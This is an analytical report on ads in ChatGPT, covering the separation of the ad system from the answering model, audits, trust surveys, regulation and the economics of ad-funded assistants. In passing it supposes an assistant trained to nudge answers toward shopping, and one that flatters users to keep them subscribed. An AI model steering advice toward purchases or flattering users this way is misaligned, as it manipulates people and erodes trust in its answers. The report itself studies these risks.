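The ad system's services, models and code are separate from those that write the answer, and a failure on the advertising side doesn't delay the reply. The answering model doesn't read the ad, which protects the answer from the kind of influence that Omar and colleagues measured. The ad system does read the conversation, and OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads* adds that it may also use the person's wider history with ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. The separation therefore doesn't help a user who would rather the ad system didn't read their conversations.

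Users can bypass this barrier themselves. According to a summary of an OpenAI interview by Stellar Moments, a button lets the user ask ChatGPT about an ad, which works like pasting a link into the conversation. If the runner presses it under the shoe ad and then asks about the knee, the model may have the advertiser's material in its context when it writes its advice. OpenAI could prevent this by answering questions about ads in a separate conversation, or by removing the material before the next question.

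An ad's position on the screen doesn't show whether the model saw it. Qiu and Mei note that Google's ads can appear above or below its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, and in some countries within them. Software could insert an ad in the middle of an answer that the model wrote without seeing the ad, and the model could have read the whole of an ad that appears in a separate box below its answer.

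Keeping the systems separate also doesn't rule out slower forms of influence. A company could train its answering model on users' reactions and reward answers that keep people shopping, because those conversations attract more valuable ads. The model would never see an ad, and no particular sponsor would benefit, but the knee advice might still drift towards things people can buy. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that OpenAI does this, but the account covers how ads reach the screen, not how the answering model is trained.

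### What an outsider could check

Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found ChatGPT's ads appear below its answers, as any user can see. This finding doesn't show whether the ads influence the answers. Asking ChatGPT wouldn't show it either, because a model can be influenced by something it doesn't mention.

Omar and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with and without promotional content. Outside researchers could do this with ChatGPT by working with a small shoe company that advertises there and switching its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days. Every day, test accounts would ask which running shoes to buy and then ask about the knee. If the company's name, or new shoes in general, came up more often on days when the campaign was running, the answers would not be independent of the advertising.

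Researchers would have to compare days with and without the campaign, rather than conversations that did and didn't show the ad. The ad system picks conversations in which someone seems ready to buy, and ChatGPT would probably mention shoes more often in those anyway. Researchers would also have to repeat the tests many times, because a model gives different answers to the same question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6%, as in the drug experiment, they would need about 240 answers with the campaign and 240 without. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 36,000 of each.

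The researchers could also put an invented word in the ad. If ChatGPT used that word in an answer when nobody had asked about the ad, the ad's text must have reached the model. This is a sensitive test for a leak, but an answer without the word wouldn't prove that nothing had leaked.

A test of this kind covers only the sponsor who takes part. It would miss a company favouring its largest advertisers but not a small shoe firm, and it would miss a general drift towards shopping, which would affect the answers equally every day. Auditors could check for these only if the company showed them the full text that the model received for a random sample of answers, the operator's standing instructions and the goals used in training. They would also need the company to let them run the same model with the whole advertising business switched off, and to repeat the test after each update, because a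 result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

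## What users say in surveys and what deployed ads have shown

In late January 2026, less than two weeks before ChatGPT carried its first ad, the pollster Ipsos asked 1,085 American adults about ads in AI search results. According to Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, 63% thought ads would make them trust the results less, and 36% thought ads would simplify their shopping. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* splits the 63% into 27% who agreed strongly and 36% who agreed somewhat. Another 24% disagreed. Ipsos aimed for a nationally representative sample, and eMarketer's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust for a Majority* (2026) gives a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points, so a clear majority of Americans expected ads to lower their trust in the results.

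### Why the forecast may be wrong

The Ipsos respondents were predicting how they would react to ads they hadn't seen. Ipsos framed its questions around OpenAI's plans, and its write-up describes "paid placement in the ChatGPT responses". The ads OpenAI launched appear below the response, so anyone who pictured a sponsor's product inside the answer was judging a more intrusive kind of advertising.

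Only a little over half of the respondents had ever tried an AI search tool. If 55% had, and every non-user agreed but only a third of users did, the overall result would still be 63%. The true split is surely less extreme, but agreement among the people who actually see the ads could still differ considerably from 63%.

The 63% is also a share of people, so it doesn't show how much trust each person would lose. The survey result is consistent with those users each losing a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, which would lower average trust by 0.06 points, a drop few studies could detect. It is also consistent with each losing two points, which would lower the average by 1.26.

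A survey question also tells people that there are ads, which they might not notice from a label, and asks what they think of them. Their answers probably partly reflect a general dislike of ads, which Tang and colleagues found even among people whose chatbot showed none. Ipsos itself warns in *Data Drops 2026* (2026) of a "say-do-gap" between what shoppers say they will do and how they spend.

*Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, by the consumer research company Zappi, reports on a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI assistants, more than half of them daily. Zappi concludes that they weren't automatically against ads, but that their trust became fragile when ads interfered with recommendations, personalisation or sensitive conversations. Few people seem likely to pay to avoid ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* puts the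 share who will switch to a paid plan at 6%.

### How the ads arrived

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard "I hate ads" and called them a last resort for the company's business (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them. Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). If the contract-violation theory is right, people who expected no ads because of Altman's remarks should have reacted worst. Forrester concludes that a company that changed its mind about having ads could also change its mind about keeping them out of the answers.

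The test began in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. A sample screen in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* shows advice on planning a potluck dinner, followed by a grocery company's ad for an enchilada kit. The ad is labelled "Sponsored", and a note says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that chats stay private.

That note resembles the explanation of authorship that raised the credibility of news sites in the experiment by Krouwer and colleagues. ChatGPT's users see the ad, the label and this reassurance together, so even a perfect measurement of trust before and after February could not separate their effects. Another service that used the same label without the reassurance might do worse on trust.

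Outsiders soon found the first ads. MediaPost reported that someone who asked for the best way to book a weekend away got sponsored suggestions from Expedia under the first reply, although some people had predicted that ads would appear only after some back-and-forth. Ads therefore reach even people who ask one question and leave.

OpenAI has since widened the audience and added formats. People who haven't logged in can now see ads, but ads don't appear in Temporary Chats or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to under-18s. In August the trade publication Digiday described tests of product carousels, which show several items side by side instead of one advertiser's single product. On 5 October Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed a format for use while ChatGPT generates a picture. The user may see several images from one advertiser, which disappear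 when the picture is ready. OpenAI says that it labels this ad clearly and keeps it separate from the picture. But because the ad shows images while the user is waiting for one, whether users recognise it as an ad needs to be tested separately.

The ads spread slowly at first and then very quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Where OpenAI offered or announced ads |
|---|---|
| 9 February | United States |
| 26 March | Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced |
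| 7 May | United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea announced |
| 18 August | 31 European countries announced for the following week |
| 23 September | More than 60 countries |
| 21 October | 89 countries |

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the latest total as 83 countries, but it also reports 63 in September and 26 new ones, which makes 89. It says more than 100,000 advertisers now use the platform, but OpenAI says over 100,000 have run campaigns since the launch, which would include any that tried it once and stopped.

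OpenAI has also changed its advertising rules. In February it said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. Its help page now says that ads are excluded from "personal health" conversations, and that some health and finance companies can advertise elsewhere if they meet OpenAI's criteria. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August.

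Advertisers can also upload a list of e-mail addresses or phone numbers and aim ads at the ChatGPT users who match, according to tests by the news site 404 Media described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matches and doesn't tell the advertiser who the matched users are. This targeting doesn't change ChatGPT's answer, but the runner might see a shoe ad because of a purchase made years ago and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had been steering the conversation towards shoes.

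### "No impact on consumer trust metrics"

On 26 March, 45 days into the American test, OpenAI updated its February post to report "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low rates of ad dismissal and steady improvement in the ads' relevance. Based on these signals, it moved to the next phase, which included the first launches abroad. The update is the only public statement from those first weeks about how real ads affected trust in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no figures for trust and did not define its metrics or explain how it measured them.

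A trust metric could be a survey question about ChatGPT as a whole, a thumbs-up on individual answers, or something inferred from behaviour, such as how often people come back. A thumbs-up mostly reflects whether an answer was useful, so thumbs-up ratings would hardly change if people began to doubt ChatGPT's integrity.

Who is surveyed matters just as much. According to Writtenly Hub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*, 85% of Free and Go users were eligible for ads in March, but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day. Suppose that ads lower trust by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale among people who have just seen one, and that OpenAI surveyed all eligible users, a fifth of whom had just seen an ad. The average would fall by only 0.04 points. If ratings vary as much as publishers' credibility ratings did in the banking-ad experiment, detecting that fall would take about 14,000 people with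 ads and 14,000 without. OpenAI would need only about 560 people in each group if it compared people who had just seen an ad with similar people from whom it had withheld the ad.

OpenAI may have compared users who saw ads with a randomly chosen group who didn't. It can assign users at random, and a company of its size would normally withhold a new feature from some of them. But it might instead have compared trust before and after 9 February, in which case a better model released in the same weeks could have hidden a loss of trust. Or it might have compared free users with subscribers, who differ in how much they use ChatGPT and probably in how much they like it. Without knowing which comparison OpenAI made, a reader can't tell whether "no impact" means a precise estimate near zero or a noisy one that wasn't statistically significant.

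Even the best of these designs would measure the effect of showing ads, not the effect of labelling them, because OpenAI labels every ad. Six weeks is also a short time to detect an effect that depends on habits or on users finding out that a purchase was a mistake.

Low dismissal rates are even weaker evidence, because users don't dismiss ads they haven't noticed or have learned to ignore. SEO-Day's *ChatGPT ads* reports that dismissals later fell by half as relevance improved. Better ads may explain the drop, but the people who dismissed the most ads may also have stopped seeing them by upgrading or choosing the ad-free option. If a tenth of users made half of the dismissals and then stopped seeing ads, the total would fall by half even if no one liked the ads any better.

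OpenAI's later statement is vaguer. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (31 August 2026), the company wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong" throughout the global rollout. A trust score could fall from 80 to 78 and still be called strong, and the post gives no figures for any country.

Still, the March claim is believable. In Revel's first experiment, a box of ads beside a news article left average trust in the article almost unchanged, and more prominent search ads didn't drive users away. Ads that appear below answers, and that most users don't see on a given day, should not lower average trust much in six weeks. This reasoning relies on other people's data, though. OpenAI could provide direct evidence by publishing the questions, the groups and a confidence interval.

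### Why growth can't settle it

ChatGPT has kept growing since the ads arrived. OpenAI counted hundreds of millions of users in February, more than a billion a week at the end of August and more than 1.2 billion in late October. This growth doesn't prove that the ads were harmless.

The total includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries where ads hadn't started, and it also responds to new models, new features and what competitors do. Nobody can observe how many people would have used ChatGPT without ads. The published figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in October could be 50 million lower than it would have been without ads, or 50 million higher because ads paid for more generous free limits.

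People can also use a service more while trusting it less. The runner might keep asking ChatGPT for recipes and routes but see a physiotherapist about the knee. A count of weekly users would not show that change, nor would it show that someone who asks the same questions as before now checks every answer.

The Dam (2026) reports on a survey of 1,001 Americans by the marketing company SearchTides. Seven in ten believed Google's AI results favoured advertisers and large brands, yet 73% preferred Google to ChatGPT for everyday searches, so at least 43% must have held both views. Those respondents may have been consistent, since someone can distrust the AI summary and still want the list of links beneath it, and ChatGPT also had ads by then.

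Use and opinion have also moved in opposite directions over time. Chain Store Age's *Despite trust issues, consumer use of AI search grows* reports on a survey of 1,008 American consumers by the agency Fractl. Seven in ten had used AI more for product searches over the past year, but the share who found it more helpful than traditional search fell from 82% in 2025 to 54%. The question wasn't about ads, so the drop isn't evidence against them, but it shows that rising use is weak evidence of what people think of a service.

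We would learn more from choices that require users to give something up. For example, we could look at the share of free users who give up messages and tools like image generation to avoid ads, but OpenAI doesn't report that share in its posts.

The staggered launch offered a better opportunity, and outside researchers could have used it without OpenAI's help. They would survey trust in ChatGPT at the same two moments in a country that gets ads between them and in one that doesn't, then subtract one change from the other:

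Ad effect ≈ (after − before, with new ads) − (after − before, without ads)

In a hypothetical example, average trust in Germany falls from 5.00 in early August to 4.88 in early October. Over the same period, it falls from 4.90 to 4.83 in a country that didn't get ads until late October. Of Germany's 0.12 fall, 0.07 would probably have happened anyway, which leaves an ad effect of −0.05. This method assumes that trust would have changed by the same amount in both countries without ads, which may not be true because OpenAI didn't choose its launch countries at random. Each launch also leaves one fewer country without ads to compare against, and 89 already have them.

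### What outsiders have counted

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, was the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads and examined who gets them. It was a sock puppet audit, which used 91 simulated accounts to represent users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. The accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa also discussed who sees the ads in an October Brookings article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

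The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised, but accounts with lower incomes received more of them. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of receiving an ad by 0.98, so an additional $50,000 would multiply them by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. An account that received an ad in 2.8% of its conversations, the overall average, would receive one in about 1% if its median household income were $50,000 higher.

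The audit doesn't explain the pattern, which could come from advertisers' targeting or from differences in what the simulated users talked about. It found no significant link with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out. If real accounts show the same pattern, an average trust score across all free users would give too little weight to the people who see the most ads, who are also the least able to pay for an ad-free plan.

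Other counts of how often ads appear vary widely. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* is based on 401,000 prompts from May and June. Deda found ads on 25.9% of 50,006 prompts that SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, ran in the United States on 23 July. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reported the highest figure, for American desktop users in September. Some of the difference probably reflects a real rise over time, since Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reported a significant increase in the share of responses with ads within about two weeks in July. Most of the gap between 2.8% and 47% more likely comes from what the accounts asked about. SE Ranking used only commercial prompts, and a chat about which game to buy is worth more to advertisers than an average conversation.

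SE Ranking also checked whether the ads were relevant to the prompts. It converted each prompt and ad into embeddings and measured how similar they were, then did the same with ads and random prompts for comparison. It counted an ad as off-topic if it was no more similar to its own prompt than ads typically were to random ones.

By this test, 14.35% of the ads were off-topic. The rate was 2.6% for questions about pets and more than 50% for news and relationships. Someone asking for the best apps for a serious relationship got an ad for a clothing retailer, and someone looking for a newspaper subscription got one for a Texas electricity company. The researchers found more poor matches by hand, so the true rate is probably higher. SE Ranking sells software that tracks these ads, but it has no obvious business reason to exaggerate the mismatches.

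An irrelevant ad makes the service look careless, which might make users trust its competence less, but they are unlikely to suspect that an electricity company influenced an answer about newspapers. A shoe ad beside running advice gives the runner more reason to doubt that advice. When OpenAI makes its ads more relevant, it may therefore make them more useful while also making users more suspicious of the answers around them.

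The same data give a rough check on whether paying for ads gets advertisers into the answers themselves. The advertiser's website was among the answer's sources in 3.63% of placements, and the answer named the brand in 4.44%. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, since a sensible answer about hotels may cite Booking.com whether or not it advertises. These low rates are decent evidence against advertisers routinely getting cited because they pay, but they don't rule out a sponsor gaining from the way an answer treats a whole category of products.

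ChatGPT showed ads on 28.7% of SE Ranking's healthcare prompts, compared with 2.6% in Google's AI Mode, and only 5% of those ads were off-topic. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because the prompts were commercial and not necessarily personal. But a runner might ask about a sore knee in one message and the best knee brace in the next. Whether an ad appears then depends on how OpenAI's software classifies each message, and the runner has no way of knowing the criteria.

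### Which disagreements are real

Ipsos's 63% and OpenAI's "no impact" could both be accurate, because they describe different things. Ipsos asked the general public to predict the direction of a change, apparently with a more intrusive kind of ad in mind. OpenAI reported on a measure it didn't name, among people who were using the product, most of whom saw no ad on a typical day. To find out whether the prediction came true, a pollster would have to ask people who have used the free plan for some months the same question in the past tense, and ask them separately about answers that had no ad.

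The gap between Ipsos's figure and Forrester's 6% doesn't show that people were exaggerating either, because someone can lose trust in a service without being willing to pay for a subscription. If both figures held for the same people, at most about one in ten of those who expected to lose trust would pay to avoid the ads. The others might think a slightly less trustworthy assistant is still worth using for free.

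The conflict between answers about Google is more substantial because the same people gave both in the same survey. Many of them thought that advertisers influenced the AI results but preferred Google anyway. Fractl's figures are consistent with this. At least for search, people tolerate a good deal of distrust before switching, so a company that tracks only its user numbers would notice a problem late.

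Zappi's respondents named three things that would make their trust fragile, and ChatGPT's record can be compared with each. On recommendations, all outside counts are consistent with OpenAI's account that ads appear below the answer and not in it. On personalisation, OpenAI uses past chats and memory to choose ads where users allow it, and advertisers can now supply their own lists of people. On sensitive conversations, the rule still stands but has become narrower since February, and ads already appear under more than a quarter of commercial questions about health.

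## What the evidence implies for funding an assistant

In the United States, the FTC Act rules out some ways of earning money from an assistant because it prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2015 FTC policy under which an ad is deceptive if people can't identify it as one and wrongly take it for independent or impartial content. FTC staff applied the same idea to chatbots in May 2023. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies about Generative AI* (2023), they advised that AI output should clearly separate paid content from unpaid content, and that people should know if an answer is steering them for commercial reasons. The staff were worried about "automation bias", which Fenwick's *FTC Outlines Five Don’ts for AI Chatbots* describes as trusting a machine too much because it seems neutral.

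That guidance isn't a binding rule, so a case against a chatbot company would have to rest on the Act. The Act covers chatbots like any other product, and the FTC notes that a practice can be unlawful even if it doesn't harm every customer. Deception would be fairly easy to prove for an unlabelled shoe ad in the middle of an answer, but much harder if a sponsor had paid to have footwear listed first among the causes of knee pain.

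European Union consumer law bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. That ban arguably covers a list of running shoes in a chatbot's answer. It applies less clearly when an advertiser pays to change the emphasis of a paragraph about knees, and in that case regulators would probably have to rely on the law's general ban on hiding commercial intent.

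The second law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires online platforms to mark each ad, name the advertiser and explain the main reasons the user is seeing the ad. As worded, this duty applies to platforms and not to search engines, and the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) had argued that ChatGPT is a hybrid of the two, partly because users can build and share their own versions of it. If the Commission treated it as both, the labelling duty would clearly apply.

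The designation also requires OpenAI to include its advertising in a yearly risk assessment and publish an archive of its ads from January 2027, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Approved researchers will be able to request internal data, which could make it easier to test whether ads influence answers. Breaches can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026).

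It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for the search function alone, and ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, so the runner's knee question might trigger a search one day and not the next. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they leave open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. Assistants with fewer than 45 million monthly users fall outside this tier.

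An operator that obeys the law has to label its ads, so its choice is mostly between labelled ads and no ads. The effect of ads on trust therefore matters most to it. The effect of the label still matters when the operator decides how visible to make the label.

### Why an operator may give up too much trust

The risk of losing money by losing trust gives an operator enough reason to keep its answers independent only if users can tell whether they are. In an invented example, an assistant has 100 million users if people believe its answers are independent and 70 million if they believe sponsors influence them. It earns $10 a year from each user with independent answers and $12 with influenced ones. Independent answers that users believe are independent therefore earn $1 billion a year, while influenced answers earn $840 million if users recognize the influence and $1.2 billion if they believe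 the answers are independent.

| Yearly income | Users believe the answers are independent | Users believe sponsors influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | $1,000 million | $700 million |
| Influenced answers | $1,200 million | $840 million |

Whatever users believe, the operator earns more by letting sponsors influence the answers. Users who understand this will expect influenced answers, so the operator earns $840 million a year instead of the $1,000 million it would earn if it could prove its independence. A credible audit would therefore be worth up to $160 million a year to the operator and would also give users better answers.

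Users who later discover the influence can punish the operator. If they discovered it after a year, the operator would have gained $200 million in that year but would lose $160 million in each later year, leaving it worse off overall by the third. Matthew Mitchell's *Free Ad(vice)* (2021) models a similar trade-off for influencers, who earn more from extra ads but lose some of their followers' attention. The risk of punishment is a weak restraint when mistakes are hard to trace, as with advice about a knee that would have healed anyway.

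In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani model advisers who earn commissions from product companies. If customers are wary, commissions can be useful because they give advisers a reason to learn which product suits each customer. But if customers naively believe the advice is unbiased, high commissions become a way to exploit them. Disclosure then protects these customers, while capping or banning commissions could leave advisers with less reason to learn what suits each customer.

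The harm from biased advice also depends on how the favoured seller responds. Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor show in *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019) that bias can help consumers if it encourages the favoured seller to offer a better deal. A shoe company that expects more recommendations might invest in better shoes, since it will sell more of them. But it might also raise its prices because customers will come regardless, and then the bias hurts those customers.

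One operator's conduct can affect its rivals too. In the study of online marketplaces, buyers who felt that one seller had wronged them tended to feel the same way about the other sellers. Suppose the discovery of influenced answers costs the operator responsible $160 million a year and each of four rivals $50 million. That operator bears less than half of the industry's $360 million loss. A rival without ads might instead gain users from the scandal, and so have a reason to publicise it.

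### What a user's attention is worth

OpenAI reported on 31 August 2026 that its ads had reached an annualised revenue run rate of $1 billion and that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is about $1 per user per year. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) lists ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, or $240 a year. Losing one Plus subscriber therefore cancels out the ad revenue from about 240 users.

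Xu and colleagues put the number of ChatGPT's consumer subscribers at more than 50 million. If all of them paid the Plus price, total advertising revenue would equal the fees from about 4.2 million subscribers, or one in twelve. At this level of revenue, even a modest loss of trust among paying customers could make the ads unprofitable.

The estimate is rough, for several reasons:

- A run rate isn't money already collected. Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access* explains that it multiplies the current monthly revenue by twelve.
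- Many users couldn't see ads at the time. If only half could, each was worth $2 and a lost subscriber cancelled out 120 of them.
- Some subscribers pay much less than $240. At $8 a month, a lost Go subscriber costs OpenAI $96 a year in fees.
- The estimate leaves out costs. A subscriber who leaves also stops using expensive computing power, and one who moves to the free plan starts seeing ads.

Growth in ad revenue could change the answer completely. OpenAI's annualised ad revenue rose from $100 million in March to $1 billion in August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $25 billion in 2028 and $100 billion in 2030, when it would have 2.75 billion weekly users. That would be about $36 per user a year, so losing one Plus subscriber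 would cancel out the ad revenue from only seven users. The forecast may well prove too optimistic, since the August run rate brings in about $83 million a month, far below the pace needed to collect $2.5 billion in a year. But if OpenAI gets anywhere near its later targets, it will have much less financial reason to put its subscribers' trust before its advertisers' business.

The comparison also assumes that ads cause subscribers to leave. Plus subscribers see no ads, so ads would drive them away only by making them trust the company less. Some free users may start paying to avoid the ads, so the total number of subscribers could rise or fall.

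### Twenty-one months of radio ads

The internet radio service Pandora measured both effects in an unusually long experiment, reported in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising and kept each listener in the same group throughout. The group with the fewest ads heard an average of 2.7 an hour, and the group with the most heard 5.0. Listeners could avoid the ads by subscribing for $4.99 a month.

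By the final month of Pandora's experiment, each extra ad per hour had reduced total listening by 2.1%, mostly because people listened on fewer days or left altogether. The time they spent listening on the remaining days changed little. Each extra ad per hour also raised the share of people who were subscribers at the end by about 0.14 percentage points and the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, so Pandora lost more than two listeners for every additional subscriber. The additional subscriptions brought in less than a cent a month for each listener in the experiment.

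The effect on listening took 12 to 15 months to level off, and ended up about three times as large as in the first month or two. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that subscriptions settled faster, in less than six months, in a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users. A company that checked its results after six months would have seen most of the gain in subscriptions but not the full loss of listeners.

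OpenAI reported no impact on trust only 45 days after ads began in ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's users adjusted as slowly as Pandora's listeners did, the full effect wouldn't be visible until well into 2027. However, Pandora's ads interrupted the music, while ChatGPT's appear below an answer the user already has. The Pandora experiment also measured annoyance more than distrust, since ads don't give listeners a reason to doubt a song. It is therefore better evidence about how long to wait before judging the effect of ads than about how large that effect will be.

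Pandora's experiment showed that hearing more ads made listeners more likely to subscribe. Without the experiment, an analyst might have concluded the opposite, because among listeners who received the normal amount of advertising, those who heard more ads were less likely to subscribe. Comparing ChatGPT users who happen to see many ads with those who see few could mislead in the same way.

### Who gains when ads pay for access

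The main argument for ads is that they pay for people who would otherwise get a worse assistant or none. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, examine this with a model of a single company that sets the quality, price and number of ads of each plan. A user's benefit from a plan is:

U = θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

Here θ is how much the user values quality and α is the amount of advertising, both on a scale from 0 to 1, while q is the quality the company supplies and T is the price. The number δ is the share of quality lost when α = 1, for example because users trust the answers less or stop telling the assistant things it needs to know. The company earns more from ads when the service is better, but better service costs more to run.

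The company can't see how much each person values quality, so it has to make the expensive plan attractive compared with the cheaper ones. If it improves a cheap plan, some premium customers will switch to it unless the company lowers the premium price. Without ads, this can make it unprofitable to offer anything useful to people who would pay little.

The table applies the formulas from Ji and colleagues to invented numbers. In this example, a full load of ads halves quality, and users are spread evenly across the scale. The remaining two numbers set how much ads earn, with 0.2 for the part that grows with quality and 0.1 for the part that doesn't.

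| Users, from those who value quality least | Subscriptions only | Subscriptions and ads | Effect of ads on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 30% | Nothing useful | Nothing useful, with ads | None |
| 30% to 50% | Nothing useful | Useful service with a full load of ads, at a low price | Better off |
| 50% to 70% | Ad-free service | Full load of ads, lower price | Better off |
| 70% to 84% | Ad-free service | Fewer ads, but lower quality than before | Worse off |
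| Top 16% | Ad-free service | The same ad-free service at a higher price | Worse off |

A fifth of users get a useful assistant only because of the ads. Premium customers never see the ads, but they pay about 3% to 5% more for the same service. Ads make the middle plans worse, so premium customers are less tempted to switch to one, and the company can charge them more.

In a model by Ji and colleagues, a moderate cap on ads can be better for users than either unlimited ads or a ban, because some ad revenue still funds the service. They mention the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill by US Senator Edward Markey that would ban chatbot ads to minors. In the model, banning ads to one group would also remove the income that pays for serving that group. A legislator could still think the ban worthwhile, since the model doesn't include the harm of advertising to children.

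The results depend on the assumption that ads make the service worse. As evidence, Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Qin and colleagues, in which users trusted the AI less when a product they had asked for was labelled as an ad, because the AI seemed less neutral. That supports the assumption for paid recommendations, but the search experiment by Sahni and Zhang found that ads can also give shoppers useful information. If ads below an answer do little harm, δ is close to zero and the middle plans are barely affected. The model also includes only one company, whereas an unhappy ChatGPT subscriber can switch to Claude or Gemini.

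If ads don't bother people enough, a company may drop its ad-free plan. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), the most profitable choice in that case is to show everyone ads, because nobody would pay enough to avoid them. OpenAI has said it will always offer an ad-free plan, but *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the company left open the possibility of ads in other paid plans.

### What people choose when asked

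Rosendo-Rios and Shukla tested how people choose between free, ad-supported and paid plans in four experiments with 1,063 participants, published in July 2026. In the first, Americans imagined that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. When the only options were a limited free plan and a $20 subscription, 66% chose the free plan. When the researchers added a free plan with ads, 70% chose that one, 18% the limited free plan and 12% the subscription. More than half of the current subscribers who saw all three plans chose the one with ads, but there were only 33 people in that group.

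The plan with ads also came with the latest AI model and all its capabilities, while the limited plan had an older model. People who chose ads were also choosing a better assistant, so the 70% doesn't measure how many would accept ads in a service they already had. OpenAI's free users got ads in the plan they were already using.

The second experiment added a $10 plan with ads. The 45 current subscribers rated the $20 plan at 72 on average and the free plan with ads at 40. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that offering two plans with ads discourages subscribers from downgrading. But they had also made the free plan worse by showing an ad after every search and removing early access to new features. They had also asked people to rate each plan instead of picking one. Any of these changes could explain why subscribers seemed more loyal.

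The other two experiments tested the ads themselves. Text, image and video ads had similar effects on how people rated the search experience, though the videos didn't move. When video ads delayed the search results, people rated the experience higher with 30-second ads (2.46) than with six-second ones (2.16). Rosendo-Rios and Shukla recommend longer ads on this basis. But the highest rating (2.85) came from people who watched short ads that didn't delay the results. That result favours showing ads without delaying the answer over making the delay longer.

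Survey results on this trade-off depend heavily on the wording. YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms?* found that 66% of British users were open to ads and 21% would rather pay to avoid them. In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, only 4% found ads in chatbot responses acceptable and 65% found them unacceptable. The first survey presented ads as a way to keep the tools free, while the second asked about ads inside the response. The second was also tiny, but the same person could sincerely accept ads to keep a tool free and object to ads inside its responses.

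App reviews are less favourable still. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) found that 91% of reviews about ads were negative, most of them concerning Microsoft's Copilot. Its conclusion that people find ads in an assistant fundamentally inappropriate goes too far. People rarely write a review to praise an ad, and users evidently dislike paying for an assistant too, since 73% of the reviews about prices and subscriptions were negative.

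### Ways to pay for an assistant

| Source of money | Who pays | Main risk to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labelled ads | Advertisers | Users may suspect that the ads influence the answer |
| Paid items inside an answer | Advertisers | Users may doubt how the assistant chose the unpaid items |
| Sales commissions | Sellers | The operator earns more if the advice is to buy something |
| Subscriptions | Users who can afford them | The operator gains by keeping people subscribed, perhaps with flattery |
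| Public money or profits from other products | Taxpayers or the company's other customers | The answers may favour whoever provides the money |

The news experiments suggest that separate ads threaten trust less than paid items inside an answer, and keeping the ads away from the model also prevents them from influencing the answer. Xu and colleagues propose a compromise in which the operator inserts approved, labelled ads between the paragraphs after the model finishes its answer. The ads couldn't change the text, but users might not know that. An operator that puts paid items on a list should at least explain why it chose the unpaid ones, since labels raised trust in biased shopping software only when the software gave such explanations.

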